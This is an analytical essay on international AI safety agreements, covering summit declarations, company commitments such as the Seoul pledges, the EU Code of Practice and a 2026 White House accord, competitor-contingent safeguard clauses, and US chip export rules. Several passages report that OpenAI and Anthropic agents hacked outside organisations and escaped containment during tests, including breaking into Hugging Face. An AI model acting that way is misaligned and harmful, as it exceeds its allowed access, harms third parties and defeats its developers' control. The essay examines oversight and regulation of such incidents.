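Weakening an agreement can lose members as well as gain them, particularly those that wanted something useful from it. The best evidence is the Paris summit of 2025. The United States and Britain had both signed the Seoul statement, which promised to set thresholds for severe risk, but nine months later they refused to sign a much vaguer text in Paris. Britain complained that the text did too little.

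A change of government explains the American record at least as well. Under President Biden, the United States joined all five pre-2025 texts in the table. Since Trump returned to office, it has joined the New Delhi declaration, the San Francisco Declaration and the talks with China. The texts it declined were probably not all more demanding than every text it signed under Biden, since the Paris statement of 2025 certainly wasn't.

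For China, the organiser and the form of the group may matter as much as the content. China signed the declarations from Bletchley, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi, and leads its own organisation. It was missing from the two Seoul texts and this autumn's two calls, which mostly came from the United States' allies. But so did the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, and the A Coruña summit was open to 85 states, so the organiser and the form of the group don't fully explain China's choices. China may also have disliked the content of the military text, or been unwilling to restrict itself while the United States did not.

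### What fourteen texts can prove

Governments didn't agree to these texts at random, and the texts are not independent of each other. The same few states appear repeatedly, and the Paris Call builds on the September call. If Canada signs three texts because its prime minister cares about AI safety, its signatures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The host, agenda, content and American president also all changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. There are too few cases to hold three of these constant and measure the effect of the fourth, which Bernauer and colleagues could try to do with 211 environmental treaties. The table also omits failed talks, as the treaty databases do.

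Another reason for caution is that signing a declaration requires little of a state, so those that sign may still refuse a real limit on training. Conversely, a government that sees no point in declarations, as Britain apparently did in 2025, might accept an agreement that achieved more.

These few cases show that a small group may take on no duties, and that an agreement with weak content may still attract few members. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, so they are sometimes willing to sign the same text on AI. These cases don't show how often small groups take on duties, or how many members an agreement loses when its drafters add a particular rule.

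Britain's plan for the G20 may provide better evidence. Burnham wants its members, which include the United States, China, India, Japan and France, to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for it: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. Because the members are known in advance and Britain has published its opening position, the trade-off between terms and membership will be much easier to see if the independent checks disappear from the final text, or if the United States stays out because they remain.

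## Company commitments and the developers that did not sign

Several developers have already promised the kind of independent checks that Britain wants in its G20 compact. One senior executive can sign for the whole firm and no parliament has to ratify the promise, so a company can commit quickly, and it can usually withdraw just as quickly.

Three texts contain most of the joint promises that matter for frontier AI. The table shows how many of the eleven leading developers, five American and six Chinese, signed each one. For the European Code, it counts signatures to the safety chapter.

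| Text | Companies that signed | Leading developers, of 11 | Notable absences | Legal duty behind the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 | 6 | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | 22 | 4 | Meta, all six Chinese developers | The EU's AI Act, which also applies to non-signatories |
| White House accord, Sept 2026 | 6 | 5 | All six Chinese developers, Microsoft, Amazon | None |

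None of the three texts has a minimum participation clause, so each applied to its first signatory before anyone else signed. In the coverage-threshold model, this would deter developers, because they join only once enough of the industry has joined. The texts attracted signatories anyway, probably because most of the promises were easy to make.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. According to the UK government, they promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach to safety. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later, and a policy brief copied on Longterm Wiki gives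 the total as 20.

All five leading American developers signed the commitments. Zhipu was the only one of the six leading Chinese developers to sign, though two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Companies lost nothing by staying out, and a signatory that broke its commitments would mainly face bad publicity.

Under the promise to stop, each company decides for itself which risks are too high and whether it has reduced them enough, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a signatory had broken the promise. The signatories' promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025 was much easier to check.

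METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such policies. All twelve had signed in Seoul. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a policy before the summit. The other nine wrote theirs afterwards, several within weeks of the deadline. This timing suggests that the pledge changed what companies published, but it is weaker evidence that they changed how they trained or released models.

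At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not provided that access by late April 2024. All four were capable of keeping the promise, so low membership did not cause the failure.

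### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

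A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so some of these results may reflect secrecy more than neglect. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives competitors little reason to keep their own. All 16 companies had signed, so the study can't show whether non-signatories did worse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025 graded seven developers on their overall safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D each, and Zhipu and DeepSeek an F each. Only DeepSeek had not signed in Seoul. One non-signatory is too few to draw conclusions from, but the signatories' grades ranged from C+ to F, so knowing that a company had signed would not have helped much in predicting its grade.

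In December 2024, however, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, had signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and do research on frontier risks. The commitments resemble the Seoul ones but set no level of risk at which a company must stop. Few of these companies have published much about their internal testing, so an outsider would find it hard to score them. They must also follow Chinese rules on AI, but an index of voluntary practices may give them little credit for doing so.

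### How the European Code works

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but since 2 August 2025 the AI Act behind it has imposed legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

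The Act doesn't spell out how to do each of these things, so independent experts wrote the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

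Suppose two developers must each assess whether their new model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and only one of them has signed the Code. The signatory follows the steps in the safety chapter, and the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, concentrates on checking that it does. The non-signatory can choose its own method, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The office may also send it more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office knows less about what it is doing.

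If a developer fails to reduce risk as the EU's AI Act requires, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its annual sales, whether or not it signed the Code of Practice. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also cut off the developer's access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). However, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

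A company gets these advantages only for the chapters it signs. It can withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign again whenever it updates the text. A company that withdraws would still be bound by the Act, so many withdrawals would damage the Code much less than they would the Seoul commitments.

In principle, the Code needs no minimum number of signatories, because the Act sets the same duties for everyone. But the number affects how much work the AI Office has. If nobody signed, the office would have to understand and assess a different method for each company. It added 38 enforcement staff in the summer of 2026, a small number to oversee an industry that spends heavily on lawyers and engineers.

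### Who stayed outside the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has the same commitments on frontier risks as the full signatories but must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

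Meta refused to sign any part of the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Refusing may have spared Meta the duties it thought went beyond the law, but it must still comply with the Act.

None of the six leading Chinese developers is on the Commission's list. Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed. Publishing a model openly doesn't exempt its developer from the Act. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some open-source models are exempt from certain documentation rules, but models with systemic risk are not.

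The same legal duty can put very different pressure on different non-signatories. Meta earns a great deal from Europeans and has offices there that the Commission can contact. A Chinese developer that gives its model away may have few European customers to lose, and people in Europe could probably keep using copies they had downloaded. The Commission's threat to close the market is strongest against companies that sell a lot there, which include most of those that signed.

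Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, Mint's *EU unveils recommendations to rein in powerful AI models* reported when the Code came out.

### What regulators have done since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during the first year they applied. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A group of researchers and campaigners had asked the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

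The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, though the Commission has not named them.

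The office then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both hacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the office judged them insufficient.

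On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed since (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents to the office but that it still lacked an overall picture. She told ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) and other Portuguese papers that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

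In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Both companies had signed the Code in full, but this did not spare them the Commission's scrutiny. That doesn't mean staying out is safer, because the Commission's interest probably has more to do with the serious incidents both had disclosed than with their signatures. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. If the Commission pursues those, its inquiries may show whether a non-signatory really does get more questions than a signatory.

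The case may also decide how far the Act reaches. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that its research exemption covers models under test. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the office won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which he said happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources add that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover an important source of danger, non-signatories would have no legal duty to deal with it, and the voluntary promises would matter more.

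### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then checks it too, and a board committee receives the results and makes sure that problems are fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test. Two companies could therefore both comply while their auditors looked for different things.

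Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). They lost no legal right or market access by staying out. Both had signed the European Code, so they don't seem to object to safety commitments in general. Their absence matters if the accord is ever to cover computing power as well as developers, because they are two of the five companies that own most of the world's computing power.

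Meta refused the Code but signed the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, reportedly drafted the accord himself, which suggests he found its terms easy to accept. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile newsletter commentary, argues that every signatory already had all four layers of control. If so, the accord required almost no change from them when they signed it.

The newsletter also suggests a commercial motive. The accord acknowledges that governments may later turn its measures into law, and smaller developers would then have to pay for controls that the six companies already have. This motive is plausible, but the controls could still be useful, because a small company with a dangerous model also needs an auditor.

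The accord has since become more definite. The White House announced several deadlines after meeting the signatories on 3 December, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim to have a board committee review compliance.

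If five companies have hired auditors by the new year and one has not, everyone will be able to see which one. The Seoul deadline worked similarly, and more than half of the signatories met it or came close. But hiring an auditor is only a start, and no announced deadline requires the auditors to publish their findings.

### How one outsider can loosen everyone else's safeguards

Some developers have reserved the right to do less if a competitor does less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, explains what the company may do if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can then lower its own requirements, under these conditions:

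- It must confirm rigorously that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. Five developers are at 8, and a sixth releases an equally capable model at 2. If all five had a clause like OpenAI's, each could drop to 3. Adding five more careful developers would not prevent this, because one careless developer is enough to trigger the clause. A promise with such a clause is fully secure only if every developer that can reach the capability maintains strong safeguards.

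The condition about overall risk restrains OpenAI more for some dangers than for others. If a competitor has published an open-weight model that helps people hack, anyone who wants that help can already get it, and OpenAI's restrictions on its own model prevent less harm. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in perhaps four to eight months, so a developer could soon have grounds to relax this kind of safeguard. The same reasoning does not apply to a model that might escape from its own developer. One company's escaped agents do not make another's any less harmful, so a careless competitor gives OpenAI no good reason to weaken the controls that contain its own agents.

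Google DeepMind has a looser provision. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that whether the company adopts the protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. It does not specify how many others must do so, or which ones, so Google could cite almost any developer's absence as a reason to wait.

Removing these clauses might not help much. A company that fell behind because its rivals took fewer precautions would be under pressure to rewrite its policy anyway, and OpenAI's clause at least requires it to say publicly what it is doing and why. Making it easy to check what competitors do would probably help more, since a developer could also lower its safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival has none.

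### How one company can bring in another

One company's commitment can also lead others to commit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within a company and see its models before release. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Sam Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

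No law required either pledge, and neither depended on a minimum number of companies joining. This may be partly because a company can safely make the pledge alone. If OpenAI had refused, Anthropic would have faced some inconvenience and extra risk of leaks, but would not have fallen far behind. Once Anthropic had committed, OpenAI would have had to explain why its models did not need the same scrutiny.

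Amodei also wanted the industry to develop AI more slowly, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. We can therefore learn little from the example of the evaluators about how many companies would have to agree before any of them slowed down.

It is also hard to know how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. Both had recently disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations and faced questions from regulators, so OpenAI might have made a similar promise anyway. The White House accord came less than three weeks later and has six signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, who need not work inside the company, which is less than those two had already promised.

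If the evaluators get full access, they could reduce the secrecy that makes racing more tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if they are free to tell the other companies something about what they have seen. Evaluators who report only to their host company would help make its models safer, but would do much less to reassure its competitors.

### What competition law allows

American and European competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or delay new products. An agreement between developers to pause training could look like such an agreement, even if the reason were safety. Each company can decide on its own to pause and say so publicly, but coordinating the decision with a competitor is legally dangerous.

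Agreements on test methods or warnings about security flaws are much safer legally, as long as companies don't use them to share commercial plans or keep others out. European law also exempts some agreements whose benefits to consumers outweigh the harm to competition, but the companies must be able to prove this.

The companies have reason to be careful about what they agree among themselves. According to AI Central, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. His agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they disclosed and contained incidents involving their agents. Developers can probably agree on how to test a model, but they would be wise to get a government to authorise any agreement on when to stop training one.

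## How states outside an AI agreement influence it

The United States and China did not sign either of this autumn's calls for AI safeguards, but both still affect what the signatories can do. American officials decide who may buy the best chips, and Chinese developers publish models that anyone can run. Smaller states can also influence them from outside, though analysts disagree about how much.

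Some of this influence has been observed, meaning an outsider has already changed what others do. Some is only a stated intention, and some is conjecture. Who counts as an outsider depends on the agreement. Singapore is part of the September call but not the White House accord, while the United States is part of the accord but not the call.

### Bargaining before signature

A state can influence an agreement that it never joins. While the drafters hope it will sign, they have a reason to meet its objections, and their concessions usually stay in the text even if it then decides not to sign.

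The clearest AI example of an outside state's influence is the Council of Europe's convention, where the United States took part in the talks as an observer. According to press reports at the time, it wanted the convention to cover private companies only in states that chose to apply it to them, while the European Commission wanted companies covered everywhere. The final text leaves much of that choice to each party. The United States signed in 2024, but an administration that opposes global regulation is unlikely to seek ratification.

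The text moved towards the American position, so this effect has been observed. But other governments had similar doubts about covering companies, so the United States may not have been decisive.

The Paris Call might be another case of a state influencing an agreement from outside. Its official copies differ on verification, and a government that attended the meeting without signing might have got verification removed, but no published draft or account of the talks supports that conjecture.

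Drafters can estimate when it is worth weakening a text to attract an outside state. Suppose a strict text would reduce some risk by 60 points with its existing members. A weaker text would reduce it by 40 points with the same members, or by 80 if a leading outsider also joined. The weaker text is better only if the outsider is more than 50 per cent likely to join. A government that doesn't intend to join has good reason to hide this, so the drafters could put the concession in an annex that takes effect only when that state ratifies.

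### Controlling the supply of chips

A state that controls an essential input can change what members are able to do, even if it never discusses their agreement. The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 is the best-documented case.

Until then, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips but could rent them in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

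The new rule regulates the rental business through its hardware suppliers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give a company based in China or another restricted country more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Linked data centres are counted together, so a Chinese company renting 700 H100s at one site and 100 at a linked site would put the two sites over the limit.

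The rule also applies to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American permission if it later uses its chips for this kind of rental. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't say, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

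A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved entities, and that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the rule's two kinds of approved status.

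Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had all just signed the San Francisco Declaration, but joining this American-led group did not exempt them from the licence requirement. Singapore and the Emirates had also signed the September call. If the signatories of that call wanted to build a testing centre in Singapore with their own chips, they would now need a licence from the United States, which has rejected the call. They could avoid the requirement by renting from an American cloud company, but they would still depend on the United States.

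The new legal duties took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The economic damage is still a forecast. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects "delays of months" for new projects with Chinese links, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'* reports a DBS estimate that the five countries have about 7 to 9 per cent of the world's operating data-centre capacity, and an analyst at Macquarie expects "a slowdown, not a halt" in building there.

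The rule may also be weaker than it looks. Officials will consider licences case by case, so they could approve many. WilmerHale points out that the department had lobbied for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that lobbying as evidence that the department lacked the power.

The United States can withhold models as well as chips. When it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models in June, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the order (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Every signatory of the later September call therefore lost access to those models for over two weeks.

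China has also used its control of supply to influence another state's rules. In September 2025 the United States widened its export blacklist to cover firms that the listed companies owned. That October, China hit back by tightly restricting exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and both governments then suspended their measures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* also reports that China has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. The 2025 episode is good evidence that a supplier can get another state's rule suspended, but so far that evidence covers only a supplier as large as China.

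### Publishing models

People in member states can download an open-weight model developed outside the agreement and run it on their own machines, even though its developer has made no commitments to the members.

Kazakhstan signed the September call, which asks for mandatory testing of frontier models. The country's two best-known Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on weights that Meta published, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Kazakhstan could test the finished models, but it had no say in how Meta trained or tested the originals. The danger here is small because neither model is near the frontier.

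Chinese open-weight models matter more because they are cheap and closer to the frontier. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that their share of American companies' use of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from about 11 per cent before February 2026 to over 30 per cent, with a peak of 46 per cent. One startup, Lindy, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek while Anthropic's models were suspended. None of these models' developers has signed the White House accord, so American companies now do a good deal of work with models that the accord doesn't cover.

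The suspension was probably only part of the reason. The newsletter also says that Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the best American ones, and their share may have started to rise before June. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch.

Once companies depend on a foreign model, they have a reason to oppose rules against it. In July, 179 American startups asked the White House to preserve access to Chinese open-weight models. It isn't clear that the lobbying changed any policy.

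No one has documented a case in which an outsider's open model made a safety rule ineffective while members were otherwise keeping it, partly because few such rules exist. The prediction that this will happen is conjecture, but it is reasonable because the best open models trail closed ones by perhaps only four to eight months.

Members can still limit how people use an outsider's model within their own borders. A government could bar hospitals or power companies from running an untested model. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Business Standard that Japan would not reject cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", which suggests that it might reject them for riskier ones. Such rules protect hospitals from a bad model but do little to stop a criminal from running one privately.

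### Rules for a large market

A large market can influence an agreement it isn't part of. The European Union didn't sign the White House accord, but the five developers that did must comply with European law if they offer their models there. Even if the accord ended, they would still have to test their most advanced models and report serious incidents to the EU.

The claim behind the "Brussels effect" is that companies will follow European rules everywhere, even where no law requires them to. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term, argued that this happens when the market is large, the regulator is strict and competent, the customers can't easily move elsewhere, and companies find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several.

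AI partly meets the last condition. A developer trains a frontier model once, because training is so expensive. If European law leads the developer to test whether the model helps people make chemical weapons, and to fix any problems it finds, users in Brazil get the safer model too. But the developer can easily switch off a feature, add a notice or delay a launch in Europe alone.

Some evidence supports a Brussels effect in AI:

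- Most of the companies that signed the European Code of Practice are based outside the European Union, and four of the five leading American developers signed its safety chapter.
- Brookings says that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, though it gives no examples from AI.
- When the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, the company changed its service for everyone because it could not separate its users. That was a Washington effect, but it shows that the mechanism can work in AI.

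Other evidence counts against it:

- In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could process images from European companies, citing uncertainty about regulation (mostly data protection law), and released them elsewhere. It split the market instead of changing the product.
- Meta refused the Code altogether, and so far none of the six leading Chinese developers has signed it.
- Most of the twelve companies with frontier safety policies had published them by early 2025, before the Code existed. The Seoul commitments had asked for those policies, so the European Union can't take all the credit.

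European law has changed what companies must do in Europe. It has plausibly made frontier models safer elsewhere, but this is still conjecture. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could provide a test. If the Commission makes the companies change how they contain agents during testing, and they make the change in their American laboratories, European law's effect outside Europe will be easy to see.

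Governments may also copy a law that companies already follow. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI that resemble Europe's rules for high-risk systems. But governments worried about the same technology could write similar rules independently.

### Founding a rival body

An outsider can also set up its own organisation and make states choose between it and the agreement. China and the United States, the two leading AI states, have founded the World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica respectively. Pax Silica's founding declaration had 25 signatories by October, compared with ten for the later San Francisco Declaration.

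Kazakhstan signed both the Pax Silica declaration, in Washington on 25 June, and the founding agreement of China's organisation, in Shanghai on 16 July.

Kazakhstan had practical reasons for both. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and that the first was delayed while it waited for an American export licence. Kazakhstan also plans a data centre with 100,000 chips, costing up to $10 billion, and can't fill it without American permission. Chinese investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (The Astana Times, 2026) reports that the country also wants a say in AI standards and has offered to host the Chinese-led organisation's first meeting.

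In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of a broader American statement on AI. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Under the draft, a state could not take part in both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

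The department has since taken a similar position on the record. According to Business Standard, it said that a government would lose its standing as a trusted partner by "substantively engaging" in projects that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Because the department specified "substantively", a state that signs China's founding agreement and then sends a junior official to its meetings might keep its standing.

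This is a stated intention, and there is little sign yet that the United States has acted on it. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described Kazakhstan as a partner of both sides on 9 November. Qatar may also belong to both groups, although most reports call Kazakhstan the only state that does. The Astana Times lists Qatar among the founders of China's organisation, and Kazinform's *哈萨克斯坦成为地区首个正式加入Pax Silica国际倡议的国家* lists it among Pax Silica's members.

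AI Central argues that countries can join both without formal contradiction, because Pax Silica deals with minerals, chips and energy while China's organisation deals with standards and training. It also quotes a person familiar with the American position, who took the small overlap as a sign that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China's initiative. If they did decline, the letter can't have been the cause, because it came to light a month after the 29 founders signed. Close allies of the United States might well have stayed out without any pressure.

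Singapore would be a better test of American pressure. It was one of the first members of Pax Silica, and it told reporters that it is also considering joining China's organisation. If it decides not to join and gives the American warning as a reason, that will be evidence that the pressure had an effect.

Brookings worries that, because the draft letter doesn't name China, the United States could also use it against a project involving only middle powers. So far the United States hasn't treated the September call that way, since it let three of the call's signatories sign the San Francisco Declaration in November. But it has little reason to object to a call for testing, and it might object much more strongly to a plan to pool chips and train a rival model.

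### Writing standards and running tests

Political texts often leave the details to technical bodies, which a state can belong to without signing the text. A promise to test models "rigorously" means little until someone specifies which tests to run and what counts as passing.

A state outside an agreement can still help write the standards used to apply it. Britain has left the European Union, but its national standards body, BSI, still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that the Commission asked to write standards for the AI Act. British experts can therefore help draft standards for a law that their own parliament had no part in. The wording matters because a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European law reserves the formal decisions on these standards for bodies from the Union and its closest partners,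 so British influence is mostly limited to drafting. The standards also deal mainly with high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, and only a little with frontier models.

States outside an agreement can influence how its members test AI models. Britain and the United States haven't signed the Paris Call, but they helped found the network of national AI institutes that the call relies on. Both countries' institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 this year. A government that had signed the call could use those results, but it would be using methods chosen by two non-signatories.

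Outside states do participate, but their influence on the content of any agreement is harder to show, because experts rarely record whose suggestion ended up in which test. That influence could also be welcome, because members get better tests if the outsiders are better at testing.

### Outsiders that follow the rules anyway

Influence can also run from a rule's authors to states that never agreed to it. The American chip rule has already produced two examples.

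Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said two days after the announcement that his country's data centres should comply. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, went further and offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against businesses that use Singapore to get round those controls. Singapore had already worked with the United States on an inspection in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly funnelled Nvidia chips to China.

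These are only stated intentions so far, since the 90-day period runs until February, but both countries have strong reasons to comply. They need the chips. The Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Private companies also do much of the compliance work. A data centre that wants new chips has to check its customers whatever its government thinks of the rule, much as banks apply extra checks to countries the FATF has listed.

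Wong also wants Singapore to be known as a trusted place to do business. Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of its revenue there, but only 1 per cent of the chips stayed in the country. A state concerned about its reputation might keep cooperating even if American enforcement weakened.

Other outsiders comply because doing so burdens them little. Some Chinese developers promised safety teams and tests under their own industry alliance. This was roughly what the Seoul signatories had promised, and the developers apparently thought it worthwhile for their own reasons. Such outsiders may stop complying as soon as a rule requires something they don't want to do.

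Members of an AI agreement could treat compliant outsiders differently depending on why they comply. An outsider that needs the members' chips will probably cooperate until it finds another supplier. One that complies out of convenience might be worth asking for a formal promise while it would still give up little by making one.

### What middle powers can use

| Channel | What an outsider needs | Best evidence in AI so far | Open to middle powers? |
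|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | A signature that the members badly want | Observed: the European convention's rule on companies | Sometimes |
| Supply | Something that is hard to replace | Observed: the American chip rule, China's rare earths | Only to a few, such as the Netherlands and South Korea |
| Publishing models | A developer near the frontier | Observed use, but conjecture about harm to safety rules | Hardly, except perhaps France |
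| Market rules | Many rich customers and a capable regulator | Observed in Europe, conjecture elsewhere | To the European Union as a bloc |
| Rival bodies | Money or technology to offer members | Stated intention to make states choose | To join, but not easily to lead |
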